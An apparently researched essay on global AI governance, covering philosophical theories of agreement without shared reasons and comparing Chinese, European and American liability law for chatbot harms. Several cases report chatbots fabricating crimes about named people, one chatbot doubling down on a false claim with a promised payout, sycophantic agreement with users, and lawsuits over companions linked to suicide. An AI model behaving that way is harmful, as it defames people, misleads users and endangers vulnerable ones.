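Some recent proposals are more specific. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends "relational impact assessments", in which developers document the relationships that a product is designed to create and the obligations that follow. Developers would have to say, for instance, whether a chatbot's name and voice encourage users to treat it as a companion, and whether those users include isolated people. This would help a regulator treat a companion chatbot differently from a search engine. But the maker of the camera could answer every question honestly and still sell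 a product that leads families to visit less often. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises, as a question for future research, how AI agents trained by reward could learn duties that depend on their role, in the spirit of *ren*.

Turning a value into something measurable can also remove what people cared about. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, describes a project that worked with 30 community organisations on images of inclusive public spaces. Participants came up with 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria. The researchers then used majority votes to convert people's judgments into pairs of better and worse images, although many comparisons had ended in a neutral answer. Mushkani does not object to simplifying, but proposes documenting the choices, keeping a record of dissent and letting the people affected challenge the categories.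 An auditor could check all three safeguards.

Courts can make Ubuntu more precise, as they have done with human rights, and South African judges have begun to do so. In 2011 the Constitutional Court ordered three schoolboys who had defamed their deputy principal to apologise as well as pay damages, and two of the judges drew on Ubuntu to explain why an apology matters. A similar rule for chatbots would require the provider to correct the false statement about the shopkeeper and apologise for it, and a court could easily check whether it had.

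Te Hiku's licence is just as testable, because a company either has permission to use the recordings or does not. A global rule could build on this by requiring providers to get a community's permission before they train on its collected speech or records. The rule would still have to define a community, and a Māori speaker who wanted to sell her own recordings would need a way to appeal if the community refused.

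## The view that countries can agree on rules without agreeing on reasons

A liberal and a Māori elder could both support a rule that providers need a community's permission before they train on its recordings. The liberal might care that the speakers never agreed to that use, while the elder might think of the language as something the living hold for their descendants. Neither has to accept the other's reason to support the rule. Some philosophers think countries could base a global AI rule on agreements like this one, but they disagree about how committed to the rule each country must be. A government can keep a rule because it thinks the rule is right, or only because it currently has too much to lose by breaking it.

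### A shared morality or a truce

The American philosopher John Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, asked how a democracy can stay united when its citizens will never agree about religion or the purpose of life. He answered that they can support the same principles of justice from within different doctrines. In his main example, a religious believer supports basic liberties because her faith teaches toleration, and a follower of Kant or Mill supports them out of respect for individual freedom. Another citizen has no wider doctrine and thinks that the political values behind these liberties normally outweigh any values that conflict with them.

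Rawls calls this an overlapping consensus. All three citizens accept the principles on moral grounds, which distinguishes their agreement from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it benefits from it. The test is whether a group would go on supporting the principles if it became dominant. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants would have failed this test. Both thought a ruler had a duty to suppress heresy, so any toleration between them lasted only until one side was strong enough to end it.

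This is a demanding test for an AI treaty. Nobody can know beforehand whether the United States or China would still obey a rule on testing dangerous models if its companies were five years ahead. Rawls's example of a typical truce is a treaty between two states with opposed interests. He was also writing about constitutional democracies, whose citizens share a long political tradition, and he left relations between states for later.

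Rawls adds that agreement on principles has no effect without agreement on how to apply them and assess evidence. For example, two governments that both ban "unsafe" models but trust different safety tests may ban different models.

A truce can still be worth having. The Cold War nuclear arms treaties were truces by Rawls's standard, but they limited the number of missiles.

### How much the parties have to share

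In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (1996) extended Rawls's idea to the whole world. He imagines countries and religions agreeing on norms of conduct while contentedly disagreeing about why the norms are right. Because each justifies the norms from its own deepest beliefs, the agreement is more than a truce. Taylor quotes the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who was certain in 1949 that only his own justification of human rights was true, but could still agree on the practical conclusions with people just as certain of theirs.

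Taylor also separates three things that critics of "Western" human rights tend to attack together. The first is the norm itself, such as not killing people. The second is the legal form, in which an individual owns a right that she can waive or help to enforce. The third is the philosophy behind both, which gives great weight to the individual's consent. A country might adopt one without the others. For instance, it could forbid chatbots to invent criminal convictions and have a regulator enforce the ban, without giving the shopkeeper a right to sue. Taylor doubts that everyone will accept the language of rights, and suspects that both the legal form and the philosophy would have to change.

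The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, argues that judges who disagree about justice in general can still agree on who wins a case and on a modest reason for it. He calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. For example, some people support protecting endangered species because they value nature, others because ecosystems depend on those species, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. Some people want companies to pay for certain harms regardless of fault because it is efficient, and others because victims have a right to it. Both groups could agree on who should win the shopkeeper's case.

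Sunstein was more interested in people who agree on particulars and disagree about abstractions, and Rawls in the reverse. Sunstein recognises that people sometimes agree only on the abstraction, as when they support racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. Someone else then has to decide what the principle requires, as with a declaration that AI must be "fair".

Sunstein gives the example of the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for American federal courts. Its members could not agree on whether punishment should match what criminals deserve or deter future crime, so they started from the average of past sentences. The advantage of such a compromise is that the side that loses the decision doesn't have to give up its theory. But Sunstein warns that the commission may have carried over ignorance or prejudice from those sentences. Countries could easily make the same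 mistake with AI, for example by agreeing that a lending system is fair if it matches banks' past decisions.

Sunstein values these agreements partly because they let people respect one another's deepest commitments. The parties can do without a shared morality, but they need someone with the authority to decide cases, and no court has that authority over AI worldwide.

In *East–West Perspectives on Privacy, Ethical Pluralism and Global Information Ethics*, the philosopher Charles Ess lets even the content of the rule vary between countries. He borrows from Aristotle, who noticed that we call different things "healthy" because they relate to health in different ways. A diet produces health, while a well-functioning kidney is a sign of it. Ess thinks privacy laws can relate to privacy in different ways too. Around 2007, he observed that Western countries protected privacy mainly for the sake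 of autonomous individuals in a democracy, while China, Hong Kong and Thailand were introducing weaker protections, mainly to help online commerce.

Ess sees these laws as different interpretations of one norm, and thinks it takes practical judgment to tell a real interpretation from a false one. This reliance on judgment is the weak point, because a government could call almost anything its interpretation of privacy, and other countries would have no agreed way to reject the claim.

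Ess accepts bargains as a minimum. He reports that China adopted international protections for people in medical research as a condition of joining the World Trade Organization, although they were foreign to its earlier medical practice. But he hopes cultures will engage with their differences, and he has criticised Rawls for settling for groups that merely live side by side. This criticism is a little unfair, because Rawls wrote at length about why an overlapping consensus is more than a truce.

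### The argument from Cambridge and Beijing

In 2020, Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues at Cambridge and in Beijing used these ideas to argue that countries could cooperate on AI much more than people assumed.

They first argued that misunderstanding causes more mistrust than people often suppose. Many Westerners believed that China barely protected personal data, although its government had reportedly banned more than 100 apps for misusing it. Chinese observers tended to treat the United States as typical of the West and to miss Europe's different privacy laws. They also gave the example of the mistaken Western belief that China had a single social credit score. They added that it had separate schemes, many of which targeted problems such as fraud and corruption in local government, and that democracies use blacklists and surveillance too.

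Translation made things worse. A 2017 Chinese plan aimed to make the country a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, but some English translations used "*the* leading centre". Eric Schmidt, a former chairman of Google, then told an audience that the Chinese government had said it would dominate the industry.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues next argued that real disagreements matter less if countries need common rules only in some areas. In those areas, countries can often agree on practice before they agree on values, as Sunstein's judges do. Pak-Hang Wong had objected in 2009 that norms reached this way might be too thin to have any moral content. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues agreed that an empty agreement would be worrying, but argued that a norm is sturdier when people from several traditions support it for their own reasons. Finally, they argued that experts can influence powerful governments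 and companies. Their evidence included Cold War arms control and the 4,000 Google employees who protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon project to analyse footage with AI. Google did not renew the contract.

Several of these facts have aged:

- The app bans are now minor evidence beside China's 2021 privacy law, which strengthens the point about companies, though not about the state's own access to data.
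- They wrote that financial institutions gave most social credit scores. The core of the system today is government records and blacklists, and officials published a draft national law on it in 2022.
- They counted 28 countries in favour of banning autonomous weapons. More than 120 now support a binding treaty on them.
- In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, so the employees' victory did not last.

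They also cited the treaty banning nuclear weapons as proof that countries can agree without sharing an ethical theory. This example was weak from the start, because no country that has nuclear weapons has joined the treaty.

The larger problem is that nobody has measured how much mistrust comes from misunderstanding. The journalist Miranda Gabbott looked back at the argument in 2023, in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, and found that talk of an American-Chinese arms race had become policy in both countries. ÓhÉigeartaigh told her that the real race was between American companies, which used China as an excuse to hurry. That claim is harder to defend now that Chinese models compete with American ones abroad. Gabbott also notes that China uses AI to monitor minorities despite the commitment to privacy and dignity in the Beijing AI Principles. A better translation would correct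 Schmidt's mistake, but it would not reassure anyone who objects to that surveillance.

### Gabriel's version for AI systems

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel (2020) applied Rawls's idea to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act in line with human values. He argues that designers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could fairly accept. Many people assume that alignment means finding the true moral theory and building it into machines. Gabriel replies that even someone who found that theory could not convince everybody else, so building it into powerful systems would impose it on them.

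An overlapping consensus is one of three ways Gabriel suggests to find such principles. Designers could also ask what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society, or they could combine people's actual views through voting and discussion.

Human rights are Gabriel's main candidate for a consensus, because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thinkers have all defended them. But he sees a trade-off. Negative rights, which require others not to harm or interfere with someone, have wide support but give an AI system little guidance on what to aim for. Positive rights, such as a right to health care, give more guidance but have less support.

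Gabriel also considers the 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines that decolonial critics cite for its regional gaps. The 84 documents it covered converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but they defined these terms differently, and companies had written the largest share. He concludes that talk of a consensus may be premature. A real consensus would need to come from an inclusive process across cultures, give concrete guidance, and keep people's support after they had seen it in practice. The last condition is particularly useful because surveys could test it a few years after a rule takes effect.

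*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) tries to make agreement easier by keeping only negative rights, but this helps less than it seems to. The right to criticise the state is a negative right, because the state respects it simply by leaving critics alone, yet it is among the rights that governments dispute most. Almost every government accepts the right to education, which is a positive right. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) keeps human rights as a common minimum, which seems more promising.

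Later critics doubt that consensus is the right aim. According to *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), every decision about a shared AI system creates winners and losers, so the priority should be to keep their conflicts from getting out of control. That comes close to defending the truce that Rawls thought inadequate. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) rejects the assumption that people's values converge if they reason well, but Rawls never assumed this, since he thought disagreement was permanent in a free society. The paper also argues that standards of evidence vary between cultures. This is a more serious challenge to Rawls, who relied on common sense and uncontroversial science to apply the principles.

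*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) draws on Rawls to argue that AI systems hide conflicts of value when they agree with whatever each user believes. Diplomats can also hide such conflicts with vague wording. A treaty that listed its unresolved disputes would look less impressive, but governments would know what they had agreed to.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, calls for many legitimate centres of oversight rather than one. Under its proposal, communities could adapt AI systems to their own idea of a good life. Countries would then have to agree on fewer questions, although communities can adapt only what the developer lets them change.

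### Which issues need a common rule

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues left it to later research to work out which issues need a common rule, but their examples suggest that countries need one only where one country's choice harms people in other countries and those countries' own laws cannot protect them. The rule need cover only that harm. Existing agreement between countries makes a rule easier to reach but does not determine whether they need one.

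Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The harm usually falls abroad, where the victims' laws cannot restrain the attacker. A country that gave up these weapons alone might also be at a disadvantage, so the case for a common rule is strong. Two governments might both want a person to approve every attack, one because it thinks killing by machine violates human dignity and the other because it fears that two such systems could start a war by accident. The second government might abandon the rule once it trusted its own weapons. Inspectors would also struggle to detect the violation, since a software update could quickly remove the requirement for human approval.

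**Medical AI** mostly fails the test. Suppose a system screens 10,000 people with diabetes, 1,000 of whom have eye disease. On a sensitive setting, it finds 950 of them and wrongly refers 1,800 people without the disease to a specialist. On a stricter setting, it finds 850 and wrongly refers 450. The sensitive setting finds 100 more cases but leads to 1,350 more needless appointments. A country with plenty of eye doctors may prefer it, while a country with few may fear that those appointments would delay treatment for people going blind. Neither choice harms patients abroad. But if the manufacturer hides a fault it discovered in one country, hospitals elsewhere will keep using the system, so a common duty to report failures makes sense.

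**Companion chatbots**, which act as a user's friend or partner, are harder to classify. People may disagree about whether a lonely widower is better off with one, and each country can set its own limits because the effects fall mainly on its own users. Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion app Replika in 2023 and later fined its American developer €5 million. But a provider might ignore the regulator of a small country outside the EU. That country would need other governments to help enforce its rules, though they could do so without sharing its view of friendship.

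Almost every government would agree that a companion chatbot must not encourage a child to commit suicide. But agreement alone does not make a treaty necessary, because a country that can enforce its own ban can already protect its children.

### When the reasons come apart

Agreement without shared reasons works best in the cases the parties had in mind. Suppose two countries adopt the same privacy rule, which bars providers from sharing a user's conversations for purposes the user would not reasonably expect. Officials in one country justify it by autonomy, arguing that people should control what others know about them. Officials in the other justify it by social trust, arguing that people will confide in doctors, banks and chatbots only if they can rely on them. Both reasons have supporters in the East and the West.

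For years the two countries reach the same decisions. Both fine a provider for selling conversations to advertisers, and both stop an employer from buying job applicants' conversations. Then some protests turn violent, and the police in each country ask the provider for the names of everyone who requested a leaflet against the head of government that month.

In the autonomy country, the police are like any other party the users did not choose to tell. Officials there would want evidence against each person, such as signs that she was planning violence, and would want a court to check it. The request for a complete list would fail even if most citizens supported it.

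In the country whose reason is social trust, whether officials should hand over the names depends on how people would react. If people would stop confiding in chatbots, officials have a reason to refuse. If most people would feel safer, handing over the names might increase trust, whatever it did to the few on the list. And if the police kept the request secret, trust might survive because nobody knew. A defender of social trust can reply that only deserved trust counts, and that trust would not be deserved if the police kept secret lists. This is a good reply, but it brings the defender much closer to an argument from autonomy, because whether trust is deserved then depends on what the people on the list could reasonably object to.

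Trust sometimes justifies stricter limits than autonomy does. If a user wants to sell her whole chat history, including what she wrote about her sister's illness, the country whose reason is autonomy might let her, since people can usually waive their own rights. The country whose reason is trust would be more likely to protect the sister's confidence.

Neither country was acting in bad faith. Both supported the rule on moral grounds, so their agreement was more than a truce, but it covered only companies, not the state. Ess could still say that both were interpreting privacy, but that would do little for the people whose names the police now had.

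The drafters could have prevented this by applying the rule to the police from the start and requiring a named suspect, a court's approval and later notice to the person concerned. Some governments would then have refused to sign, but users would at least have known what protection they had. An exception for "public security" would attract more signatures, but it would let each country follow its own reasons in the very cases where those reasons lead to different answers.

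## Who answers for harm under Chinese, European and American law

Judges in China, Germany and the United States have ruled on AI systems that made up damaging claims. Their decisions are a first test of how much the three legal systems disagree about an ordinary harm such as the chatbot's claim that an innocent shopkeeper went to prison.

### Four rulings

The closest match to the shopkeeper is Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing. In 2024 he found a claim in the AI answers of Baidu, a large Chinese search company, that he had been sentenced to three years in prison. It appeared next to a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. Li sent Baidu a formal letter and complained through a Beijing government hotline, but the claim never fully disappeared, as Legal Daily reported in *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026). He sued to have the claim removed, and asked for an apology on Baidu's home page for eight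 months, 150,000 yuan for lost work, and damages for distress. Baidu replied that hallucinations, falsehoods that a model presents as fact, are unpredictable, and that courts should not blame a neutral technology for them.

The court found Baidu at fault. It awarded Li no money, partly because the technology was young, but OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026) records that it ordered an apology. An appeal court upheld the finding, according to MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026). In September 2026 Li said he had received the apology and that Baidu's AI now seemed to block his name, according to 网易's *AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权 当事人称已收到百度书面道歉，名字疑似被AI屏蔽* (2026). Blocking his name would stop the false claim, but it could also make it harder for clients to find him.

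In December 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a different kind of claim. A man named Liang had asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it repeated the claim and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It later admitted the mistake and suggested that he sue in Hangzhou, so he sued the company for 9,999 yuan. According to *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (Song and Wu, 2026), he lost partly because the promise did not bind the company, since an AI system is not a legal person and the company had not used it to make offers. The company had also warned users prominently about errors and had used retrieval, which makes a model look up documents before it answers. Liang could not show any loss.

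The Hangzhou ruling would not settle the shopkeeper's case, because the court stressed that Liang complained of purely financial loss. Chinese law protects people less strongly against such loss than against harm to their reputation.

In Germany, two publishers sued Google because its AI Overviews had tied them to subscription traps and fraud. Google argued that it was passing on other people's content, and that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The Munich Regional Court rejected both arguments (Connor, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, 2026). German law protects search engines that only list other people's pages, but the court held that an overview evaluates its sources and makes new statements. Google had left the text up after a formal demand to remove it (ASIS, *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers*, 2026). The court ordered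 Google to stop, but the ruling is preliminary (UTS, 2026) and Google said it would appeal.

The American case began when a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. ChatGPT replied that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group as its chief financial officer. Walters had never held that post, and the complaint made no such accusation. He sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled against him without a trial. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026) lists the grounds: Riehl had not believed the answer, and Walters could not prove that OpenAI was negligent or that he had been harmed. ChatGPT's warnings about mistakes also counted in OpenAI's favour, according to Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

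The providers lost in Nanjing and Munich and won in Hangzhou and Georgia. These results follow the facts of each case more closely than any divide between East and West. Baidu and Google showed a false claim about a named person or company to anyone who searched, and failed to remove it fully after a complaint. In the other two cases, the false claim went to one user, who disbelieved it or soon discovered the error, and nobody could show a loss. But four rulings are a small sample, and the Munich and Georgia courts might have disagreed if they had heard the same case, since warnings to users helped OpenAI considerably but didn't help Google.

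### Fault and how to prove it

In an opinion of 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court made fault the general basis for liability when AI causes harm. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* reports that judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what precautions the company took, and whether it could foresee and control the risk. A provider that receives proper notice of a damaging falsehood and does not act promptly may be liable for the harm. Courts can also issue an injunction if the harm would be serious and irreversible, according to CADE's *China’s Supreme People’s Court issues AI-generated content guidelines*. The opinion is a policy document that guides judges in applying existing law and does not create new law.

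American law requires fault for a different reason, to protect free speech. Under the common law inherited from England, a publisher could be liable for a false and damaging statement even after taking reasonable care. The US Supreme Court began restricting this liability in 1964. Public figures must now prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. Private people like the shopkeeper usually need to prove only negligence.

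Actual malice is hard to apply to a machine that has no beliefs. Robby Starbuck, the activist whose suit against Google is proceeding in Delaware, argues that the chatbot's own statements incriminate the company, a theory Calvert (2026) calls "sensational" in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*. Those statements are weak evidence, because a chatbot that fabricates crimes can also fabricate admissions. A plaintiff would do better to show that the company kept the claim online after learning it was false. This approach brings American law fairly close to the Chinese rule on notice.

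Private plaintiffs have better prospects. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google after an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Customers cancelled contracts, and the company wants more than $100 million, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*. Wolf River can point to those cancellations as the kind of loss that Walters could not prove. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in January 2026 without deciding whether Google had defamed the company.

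The EU has no single defamation law, so the burden of proof can differ even between neighbouring countries. German courts can order a publisher to stop making a false statement without finding fault, but they normally award damages only if the publisher was at fault. In Paris, the shopkeeper would rely on an 1881 press law, which presumes that the publisher of a defamatory statement acted in bad faith unless the publisher proves otherwise.

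Courts that require fault must also decide how much care is enough. The Hangzhou court asked whether the company used the industry's usual methods. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended OpenAI against Walters, argued that its client led the industry in reducing hallucinations. Neither standard helps much if the whole industry is careless. An American appeals court made this point in 1932, when it held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios, although few of their competitors carried them.

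The injured person also cannot see what the provider knew or did. *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* (Wu, 2026) proposes keeping the fault rule but making it easier for victims to get evidence from companies. Zhu Xiaofeng, a Chinese law professor, goes further in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任* (2026), arguing that a company that handles personal data and generates false information about someone should have to prove that it was not at fault. The Supreme People's Court left some room for this, because its general rule gives way where existing law provides otherwise.

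### Is a chatbot a product?

All three systems can already hold a manufacturer liable for injuries from a defective product, such as brakes that fail because of a manufacturing defect, even if the manufacturer was careful. California's highest court adopted this rule in 1963, the European Community in 1985, and China in a 1993 law. The disagreement is about whether a chatbot's answers count as products.

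The Hangzhou court declined to apply strict liability, for four reasons. A general chatbot has no specific purpose against which anyone could test its quality. Wrong information is not usually highly dangerous in itself. Providers cannot adequately predict or control what their models will say. Strict liability, which doesn't require fault, might also hold back the AI industry. The third reason can also support strict liability, since one argument for it is that the company that profits from an unpredictable product should pay for its accidents.

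The EU has gone further towards treating AI as a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. However, the directive provides compensation only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, so the shopkeeper could not use it to claim for a lost reputation.

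It also excludes information as such, which may be the harder limit for chatbots. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, a lawyer could argue either that the software was defective or that the information was merely wrong.

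The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have helped people bring claims that depend on fault. Courts would in some cases have presumed that a provider's breach of duty caused the harmful output, and they could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU's 27 countries could not agree on one rule for fault even though they are fairly similar.

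American plaintiffs have made the most progress by challenging a chatbot's design instead of its words. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her case continue, treating the app's design, but not the ideas it expressed, as a product. The company settled in January 2026, so no jury ruled on her claims. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine have made similar claims against OpenAI. In a more recent suit, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

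A California jury's verdict in March 2026 suggests that such claims can succeed. Zhao notes that the jury found Meta negligent in designing Instagram and liable for harm to a young user. Like people who sue over chatbots, the plaintiff had to separate the product's design from what people read on it.

American companies have another possible defence in Section 230 of a 1996 law, which protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The two politicians who wrote it have said that it does not cover text an AI system writes itself. The opposing argument is that a model recombines other people's writing in response to a user's request. Google made a similar argument in Munich and lost. The argument is stronger when a chatbot repeats a newspaper's mistake than when it makes up a criminal conviction.

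Some states have passed laws before the courts have settled this. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Another California law bars companies from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously. Baidu's argument that nobody could predict the hallucination would face similar resistance in California.

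### What Chinese providers owe the state

The three systems differ most in what they require of AI providers beyond compensating people for harm. Under China's Interim Measures, which took effect in August 2023, a provider has the responsibilities of a content producer. If its model generates illegal content, it must stop the output, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the state.

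These duties apply whether or not a particular person is injured, and some are stricter than others. In a comment that Song and Wu published with their account of the Hangzhou case, Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains that a provider must keep banned content from appearing and is at fault as soon as it does. For accuracy, the provider owes only reasonable effort. If the authorities count the leaflet against the head of government as banned content, the provider in Shenzhen would therefore have a stricter duty to prevent it than to prevent an ordinary factual mistake. It is less clear which duty covers the lie about the shopkeeper, because the Measures also prohibit providers from infringing people's reputations.

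Filing can even help a company defend itself when its own users sue. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) reports that the Hangzhou court found the chatbot company had taken enough care partly because it had completed the required filing and assessment. This is some evidence of care, since a company that submits to safety checks has probably done more than one that avoids them. But an assessment designed mainly to protect the state is poor evidence that the company was careful about facts concerning university admissions.

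China has also added rules for AI services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. The government published a draft in December 2025, and the final measures took effect in July 2026, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The draft required providers to watch for signs of harmful use and bring in a human operator when a user seemed at risk of self-harm. It also called for training data that reflected core socialist values and traditional Chinese culture.

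Concern for vulnerable users extends beyond China. *我们还是理性人吗？* (Xin et al., 2026), a Fudan University report on American companion chatbots, discusses emotional dependence and manipulation and cites the lawsuits brought by Garcia and the Raines. California's law on companion chatbots addresses much the same danger. A California family can enforce that law by suing, whereas China relies much more on officials to supervise the provider.

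In the first stage of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI, the Chinese internet regulator acted against more than 14,000 products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to Merits & Tree. Some providers have also faced criminal charges. On 3 December 2026 a Shanghai appeal court upheld prison terms of four years and 18 months for two people behind an AI service that produced obscene content. The court also changed the offence to cover distributing the material as well as making it, according to 百姓关注's *国内首例AI服务涉黄案二审宣判AI涉黄案二审判决修改被告人罪名* (2026).

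Li's case shows how differently this system can treat a private injury. The government hotline did not solve his problem, and his lawsuit won him no money. By contrast, the 北京互联网法院's *案例丨AI生成不是免责事由！发布者未尽核实义务侵害他人名誉权应担责* (2026) describes a person who posted an AI-written video accusing a livestreaming agency of pushing a sick performer to keep working. The court in Beijing rejected the excuse that AI had written the script, and made the user apologise and pay some damages. The individual had to pay while Baidu did not, which is striking even though the cases differ in other ways.

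Europe gives a private person more room to sue or to complain to a regulator. In 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. It asked the authority to enforce the European rule that personal data must be accurate. In the United States the injured person usually has to start the case. This favours people who can find a lawyer and prove a large loss, which is easier for a company like Wolf River than for a shopkeeper.

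### Moral tradition, politics or legal family

Some writers explain these differences through political culture. Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Pluralism in AI Governance*, describes the Chinese approach as "controlled care", in which the state protects consumers while keeping ideological control. This description fits the filing system and the draft rules on human-like AI, but it fits Li's case less well, because the court protected an individual's reputation against a leading technology company.

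Moral tradition explains little of the fault rule. The Hangzhou court justified the rule by citing the technology, the wording of existing law and the needs of industry. Xiao Wan, a judge at the court, warned that strict liability could have a "chilling effect" on innovation, a phrase familiar from American arguments about free speech. The president of the Supreme People's Court has likewise spoken of leaving innovators a "margin for error", according to *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care* (Dang, 2026). American and European officials also worry about burdening their AI companies, so the Chinese government's interest in protecting industry is weak evidence of Confucian or socialist ethics.

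Legal history explains more of these differences than morals do. The Chinese Civil Code draws heavily on German law, which also makes fault the default basis for liability and treats reputation as something others must respect in itself. England and the United States share the common law, but they differ on defamation because the American constitution gives speech unusual protection. Court-ordered apologies are not distinctively Chinese, since South African judges order them too. They still seem more likely to reflect a moral difference, because American judges would probably regard them as forced speech.

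The political system best explains why Chinese providers answer so extensively to the state. Taiwan shares much of the mainland's moral inheritance and also has a civil code based on German law, but it does not make chatbot companies pass a state security assessment before they serve the public. The way the Supreme People's Court drafted its opinion also supports this explanation. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People’s Congress & the Supreme People’s Court* (2026) traces the opinion partly to guidance from Xi Jinping. The drafters did not consult the general public, but the paper infers that they consulted the Party's propaganda department and the internet regulator.

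A modest common rule on false accusations therefore looks possible. It could require a provider to correct or remove a false claim of crime or fraud promptly once the accused person or company gives it good evidence, and to pay for any harm that follows if it does not. Such a rule would have required both Baidu and Google to act sooner. Chinese courts already use something close to it, and it would not require Americans to accept strict liability for speech. Countries would find it much harder to agree on a rule about what the provider owes the state, because the Chinese government would want it to cover the leaflet as well.

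## Fairness, privacy and speech in the three legal systems

The three legal systems reached fairly similar results on the lie about the shopkeeper. The chatbot's worse answers and its refusal to write the leaflet are a harder test of whether the systems agree, because the law on them often concerns what people can demand from a government as well as from a company.

Comparisons usually give each legal system a label. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025) calls the EU's approach rights-based, the US approach market-driven and China's state-centric. These labels are a poor guide to the specific rules. China had a rule on how algorithms treat delivery workers more than two years before the EU did, and since 2025 the US government has told its suppliers what politics a chatbot should avoid.

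### The EU AI Act and its timetable

Only the EU has one law covering AI across most fields. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts systems mainly by their use. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, such as reading employees' emotions at work. Article 6 and two annexes define high-risk systems. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety checks, such as lifts and medical devices, while Annex III covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible (Articles 9 to 15).

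Article 50 requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, and generated images and text to carry a mark that software can detect. Articles 51 to 56 cover general-purpose models and set extra requirements for the most capable ones. Almost no requirements apply to spam filters. Article 50 applies to the chatbot in Paris, and the general-purpose rules apply to its model. The chatbot becomes high-risk only if someone uses it for a listed purpose, such as ranking job applicants.

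The delay to the Act's high-risk duties became law in July 2026, through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the full timetable:

- February 2025: the original bans.
- August 2025: duties for new general-purpose models. Older models have until August 2027.
- August 2026: most other provisions, including the transparency rules.
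- 2 December 2026: new bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Generators already on sale must also mark their output by this date.
- December 2027: duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III.
- August 2028: duties for the products in Annex I, a year late.

Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules for it take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore go on selling it for years without meeting the rules on bias. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

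### Unequal results in Europe and the United States

An immigrant in Paris who gets worse answers from an AI system would have to rely on older law. Under Article 2 of the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral practice is indirect discrimination if it puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The immigrant would not have to prove intent. In 2020 a court in Bologna applied a similar rule to Deliveroo, whose algorithm lowered couriers' rankings when they cancelled a shift late. The court held that the algorithm discriminated by treating couriers who were on strike the same as those who had overslept.

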